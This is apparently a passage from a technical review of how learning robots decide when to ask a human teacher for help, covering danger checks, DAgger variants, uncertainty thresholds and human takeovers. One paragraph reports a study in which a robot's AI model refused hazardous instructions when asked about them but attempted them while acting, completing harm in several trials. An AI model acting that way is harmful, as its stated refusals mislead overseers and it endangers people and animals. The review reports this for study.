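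The approval in Tireworld is much too broad. If a single rule covers all moves, an approval on the long road also applies on the short one, where the risk is the same 0.35. If the car completes the long road without a flat tyre, the robot still hasn't learned to change one, but on its next trip it may choose the short road without asking. A mistaken approval has the same effect, and the update can never lower σ again.

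The check also considers only one action at a time. On a short road of four moves, each move is within the accepted risk of 0.36, but together they strand the car on 73% of trips. Looking only one step ahead can also make the robot ask too late. In Ng and Petrick's example, the only road out of town D leads to the town where the car gets stuck. The robot would ask in D, when the teacher has no safer road to suggest.

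An alternative is to calculate the accepted risk from the cost of mistakes. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, does this for robots that use a language model to decide whether to carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about an unsafe one costs 2, and asking about a clear one costs 1. If p is the probability that the instruction is clear and the only other possibility is that it is unsafe, acting is better than asking when

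$$20(1-p) < p + 2(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{18}{19}$$

The robot therefore accepts a risk of about 5.3%. With the same costs, it would place an upright peg without asking but would ask before placing one that was lying down, and approvals on a safe road could not raise the limit. In Derner's tests, which used written instructions and no moving robot, the method carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. Someone still has to choose the costs, but that seems easier to do sensibly than approving risks one at a time without seeing what else each approval would allow.

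### Looking for another plan before asking

*Safe robot execution in model-based reinforcement learning* (Martínez, Alenyà and Torras, 2015) revised the method so that the robot asks less often. When an action is too risky, the robot first plans again without the rule that makes the action risky. If it finds a new plan, it checks that plan in the same way. It asks the teacher about the original action only if no plan is left.

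Once the rule for lying pegs is removed, the robot can stand a peg upright without asking the teacher if it already knows how. If it doesn't, it has no plan, so it asks, and the teacher shows it the missing action. In Tireworld the revision may make little difference, because a robot that has one rule for all moves cannot drive anywhere without that rule.

The new plan can still be dangerous if the robot's knowledge is incomplete or wrong. Suppose the robot may no longer place lying pegs directly, but has learned to nudge pegs along the bench and has never lost one that way. The nudging rule has no mark, so the robot can use it without asking, even if nudging would eventually send a peg over the edge. Martínez and colleagues write that the method guarantees the safety of planned actions, but this can be true only of dangers the robot has already identified, and only if its probabilities are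 right.

The revised method also stores dangerous facts instead of dangerous rules, as Martínez Martínez explains. This is sensible because the robot keeps rewriting its rules as it learns. Whenever the model changes, the robot checks the new rules against its list of dangerous facts and again marks which rules are dangerous.

The accepted risk is now also tied to the fact, so each approval covers even more actions. After the teacher approves a 5% risk of losing an upright peg, the robot accepts up to a 5% risk from any action that could lose a peg. It would still ask before an action with a 30% risk of losing a peg lying on its side, but not before another action with a 4% risk.

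### What the experiments found

Martínez and colleagues compared REX-D with and without the danger check in Tireworld, using a known-state threshold of 2. Over 2,500 simulated runs, the robot with the check had a success rate of 98% after 15 episodes, compared with 88% without it. Failures therefore fell from 12% to 2%, for about one extra demonstration on average. With so many runs, chance is not a plausible explanation. (The thesis gives the same figures when it presents the revised method, so they don't count as a second experiment.)

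V-MIN's improvement over REX-D in Tireworld cost about the same, but with the danger check nobody has to choose a value for Vmin.

The second experiment used the Cranfield assembly. All the pegs stood upright for the first 10 episodes, and from the 11th onwards one peg lay on its side. With ordinary REX-D, the robot doesn't ask for help here, because placing the lying peg directly sometimes works. With the check, the robot asked about that action, and the teacher showed it how to stand the peg up. The robot's success rate passed 90% in 11 episodes, with an average of 0.9 extra demonstrations over 500 runs.

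Those runs were simulated. Martínez and colleagues also installed the method on a real arm and filmed it assembling the parts, but they acknowledge that they ran no systematic trials with the arm and so have no meaningful statistics for it.

The number of demonstrations also understates the teacher's work, because the published counts don't include the questions a teacher answered by approving the robot's action.

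Only the revised method has figures from a real arm. Martínez Martínez had a robot clear two plates, two cups and a spoon from a table, preferably in one pile. The tableware was plastic, so an object counted as broken if it fell from a considerable height. The robot learned one model with the danger check and one without, each over eight episodes with a teacher available. It then used each model 15 times.

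| Result | With danger check | Without |
|---|---|---|
| One pile, nothing broken | 10 runs | 9 runs |
| Two piles, nothing broken | 3 runs | 0 runs |
| Something broken | 2 runs | 6 runs |

Breakages fell from 40% of runs to 13%. Most of the improvement came from the three runs in which the robot left the tableware in two piles. That was reasonable because the penalty was 1 point for a second pile and 5 for a broken object, so combining the piles was worthwhile only if the chance of breaking something was below about 20%.

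The result is encouraging but weak. If the two models were equally likely to break things, a difference at least as large as 2 against 6 would occur about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.2). This test accounts only for chance variation in the 15 runs. Each method produced only one model, so the experiment can't show whether the check usually leads to a better one. The figures also exclude anything the robot broke during the eight learning episodes.

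In all three experiments, the robot without the danger check could still ask a teacher for demonstrations, so the experiments measure only the added benefit of asking about dangerous actions. Measuring the benefit of having a teacher at all would require a robot that marks dangerous rules and looks for other plans but has nobody to ask. That robot might do fairly well if it already knew the safe action, as Ng and Petrick's list of dead ends suggests, but it would do badly with the lying peg if it had never learned to stand one up.

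### Does something have to break first?

The danger check normally starts working only after the robot has reached a dead end. An engineer could presumably add "the peg is out of reach" to the list of dangerous facts before the first trial, but the robot would still need to learn which actions put pegs out of reach, which it learns mostly from pegs that roll away.

Robots with neural networks face the same difficulty. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise states from which the robot can't recover. When the network predicts that the robot is stuck, the robot calls a person, who resets the scene and labels some of the recent states as recoverable or not.

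The labelling takes little effort because every state after an irrecoverable one is also irrecoverable. The person can start in the middle of the recording and halve the search each time, so about 14 labels are enough to find the first irrecoverable state among 10,000 steps. On difficult object-handling tasks, the robot needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps. But Xie and colleagues accept that it will inevitably enter some irrecoverable states while it explores. Excuses identify a cause, such as the flat tyre, but they require a symbolic description of the scene. The network works without that description, but it learns only which states to avoid.

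A robot can sometimes discover a forbidden action without trying it, by comparing its own plan with the teacher's. *User Interactions and Negative Examples to Improve the Learning of Semantic Rules* (Suárez-Hernández, Andriella and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in INPRO2, a system that lets therapists teach a robot new board exercises for patients with cognitive impairment.

In one exercise, odd numbers move right and even numbers move up, one square at a time. After a few examples, the robot combined these into one rule that let it move any number to any empty square. With that rule, it could reach the goal in fewer moves than the teacher. The robot took this as a sign that its rule was too permissive, and asked whether the teacher could have moved the number 113 straight to its final square. The teacher answered no, and the robot split the rule in two again.

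Suárez-Hernández and colleagues compared this strategy with asking about random moves, in 1,000 simulated teaching sessions per exercise. These are the averages for two of the exercises:

| Exercise | When the robot asks | Demonstrated moves | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd and even numbers | After 15% of moves, at random | 12 | 2 |
| Odd and even numbers | After every move, if it can | 7 | 5 |
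| Odd and even numbers | When its own plan is shorter | 7 | 1 |
| Spelling a word | After 15% of moves, at random | 15 | 2 |
| Spelling a word | After every move, if it can | 10 | 8 |
| Spelling a word | When its own plan is shorter | 15 | 2 |

The strategy works very well when the mistaken rule creates a shortcut. In the spelling exercise, the mistaken rule placed letters in the wrong order. Because this saved no moves, the robot had to rely on the strategy's occasional random questions, and it did no better than a robot that asked at random.

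This kind of question would suit the peg task. The teacher stands the peg up before placing it, but a robot whose model predicts that it can place a lying peg directly would find a shorter plan. Before losing any pegs, the robot could ask why the teacher took the extra step. INPRO2 would need changes first, because its rules only allow or forbid a move and can't represent an action that works 70% of the time. It also assumes that the teacher is always right.

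### Asking because the robot is unsure

*Efficient behavior learning in human–robot collaboration* (Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes, 2017) describes a robot that decides whether to ask based on how uncertain it is about what the teacher wants. The robot helps a person build a toolbox by handing over parts and holding them in place. It learns from the person's past choices and instructions which action they would want next, but it doesn't predict accidents.

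To estimate its uncertainty, the robot trains 50 models, each on a random 40% of its data. Every model gives each possible action a score. For a given choice of action, the robot calculates how far each model's scores would have to shift for that action to come out best, and averages the results:

$$r = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{n=1}^{50} \min_{q\,\in\,Q} \lVert q - q_n \rVert$$

Here q_n is the list of scores from model n, and Q contains all lists in which the chosen action has the highest score or ties for it. Suppose that 45 models score "hold the side panel" 0.2 above "fetch the handle", and the other 5 score it 0.2 below. The lists from the 45 models are already in Q, so their distance from it is 0. Each of the other 5 lists reaches Q if both scores shift by 0.1, a distance of about 0.14. The risk of holding the panel is therefore 5/50 × 0.14 = 0.014. If this is above a threshold that the user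 has set, the robot asks before acting. Otherwise it goes ahead.

Lowering the threshold led to more instructions from the person and fewer errors. In the simulated toolbox task, a robot with one low setting needed 56 explicit instructions over 20 assemblies. A robot that trained on ten complete demonstrations and then stopped learning needed 115, and made only 0.3 fewer errors. On a real Baxter robot, Munzer and colleagues set the threshold low enough to prevent errors altogether. The person had to correct 22 of the robot's proposals in the first assembly, 6 in the second and 4 in the third.

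An error here is an action the person didn't want, which may be harmless. The risk estimate was also less reliable in the toolbox task than in a simpler task with blocks. Wrong decisions often had estimated risks as low as those of correct ones, so the robot made some errors even with a very low threshold.

A robot that can break things probably needs both a danger check and a measure of disagreement between its models, because they detect different problems. If the robot has often seen people place lying pegs directly, all 50 models will agree on that action, and the robot won't ask, no matter how many pegs roll away. The danger check would catch this after the first loss or two. In an unfamiliar situation, the models may disagree before anything has gone wrong, when the danger check has no marked rule to use.

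The robot also needs to run this check as a separate step before it moves. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) tested a robot controlled by an AI model on hazardous instructions involving a knife, vitamins and a cat. The model attempted the hazardous action in all 15 trials and completed the harm in 4. While acting, it reasoned almost entirely about grasping and motion, and mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 calls to the model. When the researchers asked it about the same instructions before the first movement, with the same camera images, it declined all 15 and declined none of 15 harmless ones.

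## How do robots with neural-network policies decide when to ask?

REX-D and V-MIN use their plans to decide when to ask, but a robot with a neural-network policy usually has no planner. The network turns camera images or sensor readings directly into movements, and it produces a movement even when the input is unfamiliar. The robot therefore needs another signal for when to ask, usually a number that it compares with a threshold.

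### How small errors add up

Such a network can be trained to copy recorded demonstrations, and it then works well in situations that the teacher visited. But if the gripper drifts slightly off the teacher's path, the network receives an image unlike its training data, makes a larger error, and moves the gripper further off the path. The recordings rarely show how to recover, because a competent teacher rarely gets into such positions.

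Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the harm. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the network chooses differently from the teacher in a situation that the teacher would visit. If J is the expected total cost, π the copy and π* the teacher, then

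$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

T is squared because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps that can go wrong after it. With ε = 0.001, copying may add up to 10 to the cost when T = 100 and up to 90 when T = 300.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner performs the task, the teacher labels every state it reaches with the action they would have taken, and the network trains again on all the data so far. After enough rounds, at least one of the learned policies satisfies (leaving out a constant)

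$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learners visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. If the teacher can repair any mistake at a cost of 2, the same numbers limit the extra cost to 0.2 instead of 10. But if a wrong action sends the peg off the bench and every remaining step then costs 1, u can be close to 100 and the limit is again about 10, so DAgger loses its theoretical advantage in tasks where the teacher can't recover from a mistake.

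Collecting data with DAgger is not safe either, because the teacher's labels go into the training set and don't stop the robot. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) point out in *EnsembleDAgger* that the original algorithm may let the learner act even when its proposed action is highly unsafe. Zhang and Cho (2016) add in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that people label badly when they can't feel the effect of their own steering, and that constant labelling exhausts them. Later methods hand control to the teacher in some states, so they need a test to identify those states.

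### Low confidence

In the system of Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, the robot chooses from a fixed list of actions and acts alone only if

$$c > \tau_{\text{conf}} \quad\text{and}\quad d < \tau_{\text{dist}}$$

where c is the policy's confidence in its chosen action and d is the distance from the current state to the nearest demonstrated one. Otherwise it stops and requests a demonstration. Low confidence usually means that the teacher did different things in similar states. A large distance means that the teacher has shown nothing similar, and Chernova and Veloso set that threshold at three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations.

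The second test is needed because confidence alone can be badly wrong. If the demonstrated states form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle, where they have no data. For example, a robot that had practised only with pegs around the edge of a bench might be most confident about a peg in the centre.

In a simulated driving task, the robot needed fewer demonstrations when it chose them itself than when the teacher chose. It still made mistakes, and Chernova and Veloso found that the teacher's corrections of those mistakes were critical to the final result. Confidence also measures how consistent the teacher was, not how well the action works. (The method assumes that the robot can pause while it waits, which suits an arm at a bench better than a car.)

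### Disagreement with the teacher

Zhang and Cho built SafeDAgger around a different question, which is how far the robot's action would be from the teacher's. The difference is

$$\epsilon(s) = \lVert \pi(s) - \pi^*(s) \rVert^2$$

and a second network learns to predict whether it exceeds a threshold τ. Once that network has trained on labelled examples, the robot can make the prediction without troubling the teacher. In a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the teacher, SafeDAgger needed far fewer labels than DAgger and crashed less.

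The same difference between the policy's action and the teacher's can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. A gripper can stray by a centimetre in empty space, but not while lowering a peg into a hole. Menda and colleagues therefore argue that any single threshold τ will be too strict far from danger and too lax close to it. The choice of what to compare also matters. Zhang and Cho compared steering angles and ignored the brake, so a policy that matched the teacher's steering but failed to brake for a car ahead would have counted as agreeing with the teacher.

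EnsembleDAgger trains several networks on the same demonstrations and adds their disagreement as a measure of doubt. The robot may act only if

$$\lVert \bar a(s) - a^*(s) \rVert^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2(s) \le \chi$$

where ā is the networks' average action, a* is the teacher's, and σ² is the variance between the networks. Menda and colleagues reason that teachers keep well away from danger, so an unfamiliar state is more likely to be a dangerous one. Variance then serves as a rough substitute for knowing where the danger is.

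As *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the method, the teacher supplies an action at every time step. A program standing in for a human teacher can do this, but requiring it of a person defeats the purpose of having the robot ask only when it needs help. To avoid this, the robot can use only the second condition, but it will then miss dangers in familiar places and, as with Munzer and colleagues' 50 models, mistakes on which all the networks agree.

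### Novelty, risk and a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, keep the ensemble but add an estimate of whether the robot will succeed. They were concerned about bottlenecks, such as putting an object on a crowded shelf, which the robot may have seen many times and still find difficult. ThriftyDAgger makes a request if

$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q(s,a) > \beta$$

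Novelty is the variance within the ensemble. Q̂ is a learned estimate of the chance that the policy will reach the goal, discounted so that later success counts for less.

The algorithm sets the thresholds δ and β from a request budget that the user chooses. If the budget is 1% of time steps, the algorithm puts each threshold at the level that 1% of past states exceeded. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, the two tests triggered at 1.15% and 0.79% of steps, nearly twice the budget in total.

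| Method | Success alone, after training | Requests or takeovers per training episode |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 24% | none |
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 3.89 |
| HG-DAgger (human takeovers) | 57% | 1.49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49% | 0.99 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49% | 0.79 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 0.88 |

Both tests contribute. However, the teacher did more work per request because ThriftyDAgger returns control only when the risk has fallen well below the level that triggered the request. The teacher performed about 44 actions per episode with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 20 with SafeDAgger. When the teacher remained available after training, ThriftyDAgger completed all 20 test runs with an average of 1.35 requests per run. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs, it succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and 15 of 15 with help.

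A budget limits how much of the teacher's time the robot uses, but it doesn't ensure that the robot asks whenever the workpiece is in danger. If 5% of the states that a robot visits are dangerous, a risk threshold that flags 1% of states will miss at least four fifths of the dangerous ones, however good the estimate is. If none are dangerous, the robot will still ask. Discounting also makes the start of a long task look more dangerous than it is. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a Q̂ of about 0.37, and so an estimated risk of 0.63.

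### Thresholds that correct themselves

All these thresholds come from past data, and they can be wrong if conditions change. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts error margins around any model's predictions and adjusts the margins until they contain the truth as often as the user requires. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, apply it to robots that get feedback only now and then. The robot predicts that the teacher's action will lie within q of its own, and asks if this margin is too wide. After each time step, it updates the margin:

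$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma}{p_t}(\text{err}_t - \alpha)\,\text{obs}_t$$

Here obs is 1 if the teacher gave an action and 0 otherwise, err is 1 if that action fell outside the margin, α is the accepted share of misses, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. Dividing by p, the probability of getting feedback at that step, makes up for the steps without feedback.

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.5, a miss widens the margin by 0.09 and a hit narrows it by 0.01. The margin therefore settles where there are nine hits for every miss, which is the 90% coverage the user wanted. In a test where a robot arm wiped a line off a board, the teacher switched from straight strokes to zigzags. The robot's margin grew, and it asked more often and learned the new technique faster than with EnsembleDAgger.

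The guarantee covers only the average over a long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. All the misses could fall in the one second when the peg is over the hole. Another problem is that the robot doesn't ask when it is confident. If nobody takes over unasked, obs stays at 0 and the margin doesn't change, so the robot can stay confident and wrong until a person notices.

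### Robots that know several right answers

Many recent robots use a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of movements. It can learn two good ways round an obstacle and pick one. An ensemble handles this badly, because if one network goes left and another goes right, the variance of their outputs is high even though both are correct.

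*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) instead uses a single policy and its own training error. During training, the network learns to remove noise added to demonstrated movements. During use, the robot adds noise to the movement it has just planned and measures how well the network removes it. A large error suggests that the situation and the plan are unlike anything in the demonstrations. The robot typically asks when the error exceeds 99% of those in the training data, though in some tasks it asks only after this happens two steps in a row.

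To test this, Lee and colleagues trained policies that succeeded about half the time, ran each for 100 simulated episodes without help, and recorded when they would have asked for it. In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block into place. The demonstrations came from either one teacher program or two that turned the block in opposite directions.

| Demonstrations | Method | Would have asked in failed episodes | Would have asked in successful episodes |
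|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | Ensemble | 100% | 89% |
| One teacher | ThriftyDAgger | 100% | 98% |
| One teacher | Diff-DAgger | 83% | 8% |
| Two teachers | Ensemble | 29% | 10% |
| Two teachers | ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 34% |
| Two teachers | Diff-DAgger | 100% | 48% |

With one teacher, the older methods caught every failure by asking almost every time. With two teachers, the ensemble missed 71% of failures. Lee and colleagues think it missed so many because the networks disagreed so much on the training data that the threshold ended up too high.

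Better requests also led to better policies. When the robot had to plug in a charger using camera images, Diff-DAgger reached 84% success after 100 demonstrations, 20 of them given in advance, compared with 47% for ThriftyDAgger and 49% for copying. On a real arm, with 20 trials per task, Diff-DAgger succeeded in 80% of trials at stacking cubes, compared with 60% for copying, and in 95% at loading bread into a toaster, compared with 80% for copying.

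### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model often produces movements as a string of *tokens*, the units in which language models produce text, and gives a probability for each. Improbable tokens may therefore be a sign of uncertainty. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) tested this idea with π0-FAST, one such model. They calculated four measures of uncertainty for every token and trained a small network to predict from the whole sequence whether the robot needed help.

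They compared two ways of labelling the training data. In the first, an expert marked each step in which the robot made no progress, which is slow and rather subjective. In the second, the label recorded only whether the whole attempt succeeded. The network trained on step-by-step labels called for help in 47% of the steps in failed attempts and 5% of those in successful ones. With whole-attempt labels, the figures were 11% and 1%, and with a conformal threshold on a single uncertainty score, they were 12% and 3%. The pattern of uncertainty over time is evidently more informative than its level. But even the best version first called for help after five or six steps of about 15, which may be too late for a peg that rolls.

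The most complete recent system is R2-VLA, which Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. At each decision, it looks up similar demonstrations in a memory and gives them to the model as examples. A small added network predicts how far the model's action is from the expert's, much as in SafeDAgger. If the prediction exceeds a threshold λ, the robot asks the expert and adds the answer to the memory.

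The new part is how the system chooses λ. The user states an acceptable failure rate. The robot then attempts a set of test tasks with each candidate threshold, and a statistical test discards every candidate that might fail too often. The system picks the remaining candidate with the fewest requests. Suppose there are ten candidates, 100 test tasks and an acceptable failure rate of 20%, and the user wants at most a 10% chance of approving any bad threshold. Each candidate then has to pass at the 1% level, which means failing no more than 10 of its 100 tasks. The margin is this wide because a bad threshold could easily look good by luck.

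Liu and colleagues tested R2-VLA with three models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks.

| Model | Success without help | Success with requests | Share of decisions in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

For π0-FAST, asking at random but equally often gave 65.5%, so the timing of the requests accounted for most of the gain. Asking when token uncertainty or image distance crossed a threshold took more requests (about 59% of decisions) and achieved less.

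These results are still disappointing for anyone who wants the robot to work unsupervised. The expert, another trained policy, answered half of all decisions, and a person asked that often would find it easier to do the job themselves. Even with that much help, the robot failed in 28% of episodes. On the longest tasks, the target success rate was only 40%, so a robot could meet its "risk requirement" and still fail more than half the time. Calibration also requires running the robot and counting its failures, and it must be repeated whenever the memory changes. Those failures do no damage in simulation, but with a real arm they could break parts.

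### Failures without a request

The worst case for every method here is a network that is confident but wrong. Lee and colleagues consider a missed failure more harmful than a needless request, which takes only some of the teacher's time. In one episode of their charger task, the charger began to slip in the gripper. With Diff-DAgger, the robot asked for help after 9.1 seconds, as the grip was failing. With ThriftyDAgger, it kept trying to plug the charger in and asked at 14.7 seconds, after dropping it. With the ensemble, it never asked, and the episode timed out at 25 seconds.

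Diff-DAgger would have asked for help in 68% of all failed charger episodes, so about a third of its failures came without warning. The paper reports 22% and 26% for the other two methods, but these figures may be unreliable, because the paper also gives those methods accuracies of 37% and 21%, which are arithmetically impossible given their other rates in the same test.

A missed failure was easy to correct in these experiments because the teacher took over automatically when time ran out. A time limit helps when a robot gets stuck, but not when it has broken something.

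No threshold can remove the problem completely, because lowering it produces more needless requests. Training on mistakes seems to help more. Liu and colleagues deliberately gave their model misleading examples from memory while training the added network, so that the network could learn when the model goes wrong despite having apparently relevant advice. This prepares the robot only for the kinds of mistakes included in the training.

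### When is asking worth it?

A robot can be very unsure about something that doesn't matter, or unsure in a way that a person can't fix. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a navigation robot on records of how helpful past interventions were, so that it asks when help is likely to be useful. The robot explored more efficiently with fewer unnecessary alerts, and novice operators benefited most.

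Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, put the decision in terms of costs. Before each episode, the robot either asks the teacher to perform the whole task, at a cost of 1, or tries it alone. If it fails, someone has to rescue it, at a cost of 5. If p is the robot's chance of success and the teacher always succeeds, it should ask when

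$$5(1-p) > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad 1-p > 20\%$$

The robot has to estimate p from experience. It uses the results of its last 50 episodes, giving most weight to those that passed through states similar to the new starting position. This produces an estimate p̂ and a standard deviation σ̂, which is large if the robot has little relevant experience. Rigter and colleagues then use an upper confidence bound, which means that the robot assumes its chance of success is at the high end of the plausible range. It asks only if

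$$5(1 - \hat p - k\hat\sigma) > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad 1-\hat p > 20\% + k\hat\sigma$$

where k (α in the paper) sets the degree of optimism. Suppose the estimated chance of failure is 40%, σ̂ is 0.25 and k is 1. The robot acts as if the chance were 15%, so it tries. After more experience, σ̂ might fall to 0.05 with the same estimate. The robot then acts as if the chance were 35%, so it asks.

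Uncertainty thus makes this robot ask *less*, the opposite of its effect in every other method in this section. As with R-MAX's optimism, the reason is that the robot has to try things to find out what it can do. In the experiments, the initial estimate was an 80% chance of success with a standard deviation of 0.35. With k = 1, the optimistic chance of failure is below zero, so the untrained network makes the first attempt.

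A robot that can break things should probably add the uncertainty term rather than subtract it, asking when 1 − p̂ + kσ̂ exceeds 20%. However, such a robot might keep asking forever, because its own attempts drop out of the 50-episode window while the teacher performs the task, and its uncertainty grows. An optimistic robot responds to the same growth in uncertainty by trying again.

The cost rule worked well on a harder simulated task but made little difference on an easier one. Over 1,200 episodes of the harder task, pushing a block, the total cost was 758 with k = 2, including 220 demonstrations. It was 934 with 400 demonstrations given at the start, and 4,947 with reinforcement learning alone. On the easier task, navigation, the best total with requests was 358, slightly worse than the 349 reached with 130 demonstrations at the start. A real robot then learned to drive through a partly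 closed door over 400 episodes. The total was 442 with 142 requested demonstrations and 517 with the same number given at the start. Since each demonstration adds 1 to the total and each failure adds 5, the robot failed 60 times with requests and 75 times without them. This is encouraging, although each method had only one run.

In these experiments, a failure meant that somebody had to rescue the robot. If a failure instead destroys a part worth 100 demonstrations, the robot should ask whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1%. This threshold is easy to calculate, but the chance of failure is hard to estimate, because the robot would need about 300 similar attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance was below 1%.

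### Choosing what to be shown

A robot can also choose the situations in which it gets demonstrations. Rigter and colleagues' robot does this indirectly, by asking for a demonstration when it predicts that it will fail from its starting position. With a limit of 120 block-pushing demonstrations, it reached a high success rate sooner than a robot that received all 120 at the beginning.

Hou, Eiben and colleagues (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, let the robot plan a course of lessons from easy to hard. The teacher first demonstrates the whole task once. The robot starts practising from near the end of that demonstration, where little remains to be done, and works backwards towards the beginning. Before each round, it tests itself on several starting situations and gives each one a score:

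- 3 if it sometimes succeeds there, but less often than a set standard
- 2 if it never succeeds
- 1 if it already meets the standard

It then practises in the situation with the highest score. At regular intervals, it also requests a demonstration from a new starting situation about as difficult as the stage it has reached. If the task is to push a cube to a target, for instance, the new starting position might be the same distance from the target but in another direction.

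In four simulated tasks with obstacles, this produced higher final success rates than three other ways of learning from demonstrations, and took less practice. In a study with 26 people, teachers also needed less time and had fewer failed demonstrations than with another method in which the robot chose the situations. Hou and colleagues attribute this partly to the gradual progression, which spares the teacher from jumping between unrelated situations. The participants also taught better afterwards without the robot's guidance, including on tasks they hadn't seen.

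The method requires each starting situation to be set up. A simulator does this instantly, but in a physical version of the peg task, a person would have to put the peg halfway into the hole, then just above it, then on the bench. The scoring rule also favors situations where the robot sometimes fails, because it learns most from them. This works well for cubes in a simulator, but a robot with fragile pegs would need to weigh what it might learn from each situation against what it might break.

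## What do human takeovers add to reinforcement learning on real robots?

Many physical robots now learn with the help of human takeovers, without any test for when the robot should ask for help. The teacher takes over with a hand controller, and the robot stores the teacher's actions along with its own and learns from both. This method has produced some of the best success rates in robot learning, often after only an hour or two of practice. Its effect on safety is much less clear, because researchers rarely count accidents.

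### HIL-SERL, step by step

The usual yardstick is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. It works as follows:

1. The teacher steers the arm to record about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task, which takes about five minutes. A network learns to tell them apart from camera images. Its output becomes the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
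2. The teacher gives 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task. These go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot starts to practise, and its own steps go into a separate practice buffer.
4. When the teacher takes over, the teacher's steps go into both buffers.
5. Meanwhile, a learning program draws half of its training data from each buffer and regularly sends the robot an updated policy.
6. The teacher steps in often at first and less often as the robot improves, until the takeovers stop.

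The equal split gives the teacher's actions a lot of weight. When the robot learned to insert a memory card, the 20 demonstrations contained at most 2,000 steps, while practice produced 32,000. By the end of training, not counting takeovers, the program was drawing each demonstrated step at least 16 times as often as each practice step.

The robot doesn't simply copy these actions, though. The algorithm is *off-policy*, which means that it can learn from actions its current policy would not choose. It estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. After a recorded step from s to s′, it moves this estimate towards

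$$r + \alpha\,Q(s', a')$$

where r is the reward, α is the discount factor and a′ is the action that the policy would choose in s′. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimates, so the robot can abandon a clumsy action of the teacher's once it finds a better one.

The next table compares HIL-SERL with imitation on six of the tasks, with 100 trials for each.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
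|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Insert a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Pick up a USB plug and insert it | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

For most tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, trained with as many episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers. For Jenga, it was plain copying from 50 demonstrations. Both methods had a teacher, so the advantage came mainly from learning by reward. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task instead of 9.6. A run of 100 successes is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, but it is impressive for robots that learned from camera images in a few hours.

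### Learning without the takeovers

Luo and colleagues repeated three tasks with less human help. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any task. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it succeeded in 48% of trials with the memory card and 0% with the dashboard panel. The full method, which includes takeovers, reached 100% on both with about a tenth as many initial demonstrations. As in the earlier work by Walsh and colleagues, help seems to be more useful after the teacher has seen what the robot gets wrong.

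In the third task, flipping an object in a pan, the robot reached 100% without takeovers. This is weak evidence about the value of takeovers, because a person can't usefully correct a flip halfway through, and Luo and colleagues regarded takeovers as difficult and undesirable in that task.

These comparisons measure success but don't measure harm. Luo and colleagues say that takeovers are crucial when the robot is heading for a state it can't recover from, but they don't count collisions or broken parts. Their best evidence that training was gentle is that the computer started up after the robot had assembled its parts. The teacher doesn't deserve all the credit for that, because the arm's low-level controller also had built-in limits designed to make random exploration safe.

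### The teacher decides when to help

The robot in HIL-SERL never requests help, so this is not active learning in the strict sense, although Luo and colleagues write that their system "queries" a human operator. Takeovers eventually fell to zero, but someone had to keep watching to know that they were no longer necessary.

HIL-SERL is also model-free. Its update uses the next state the robot recorded rather than a predicted one, so the robot can't simulate letting go of a peg before doing it. The four newer systems below don't plan with a learned model of what actions do either. They therefore differ from autonomous model-based robots both in having a teacher and in lacking a model.

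### Small corrections to a large policy

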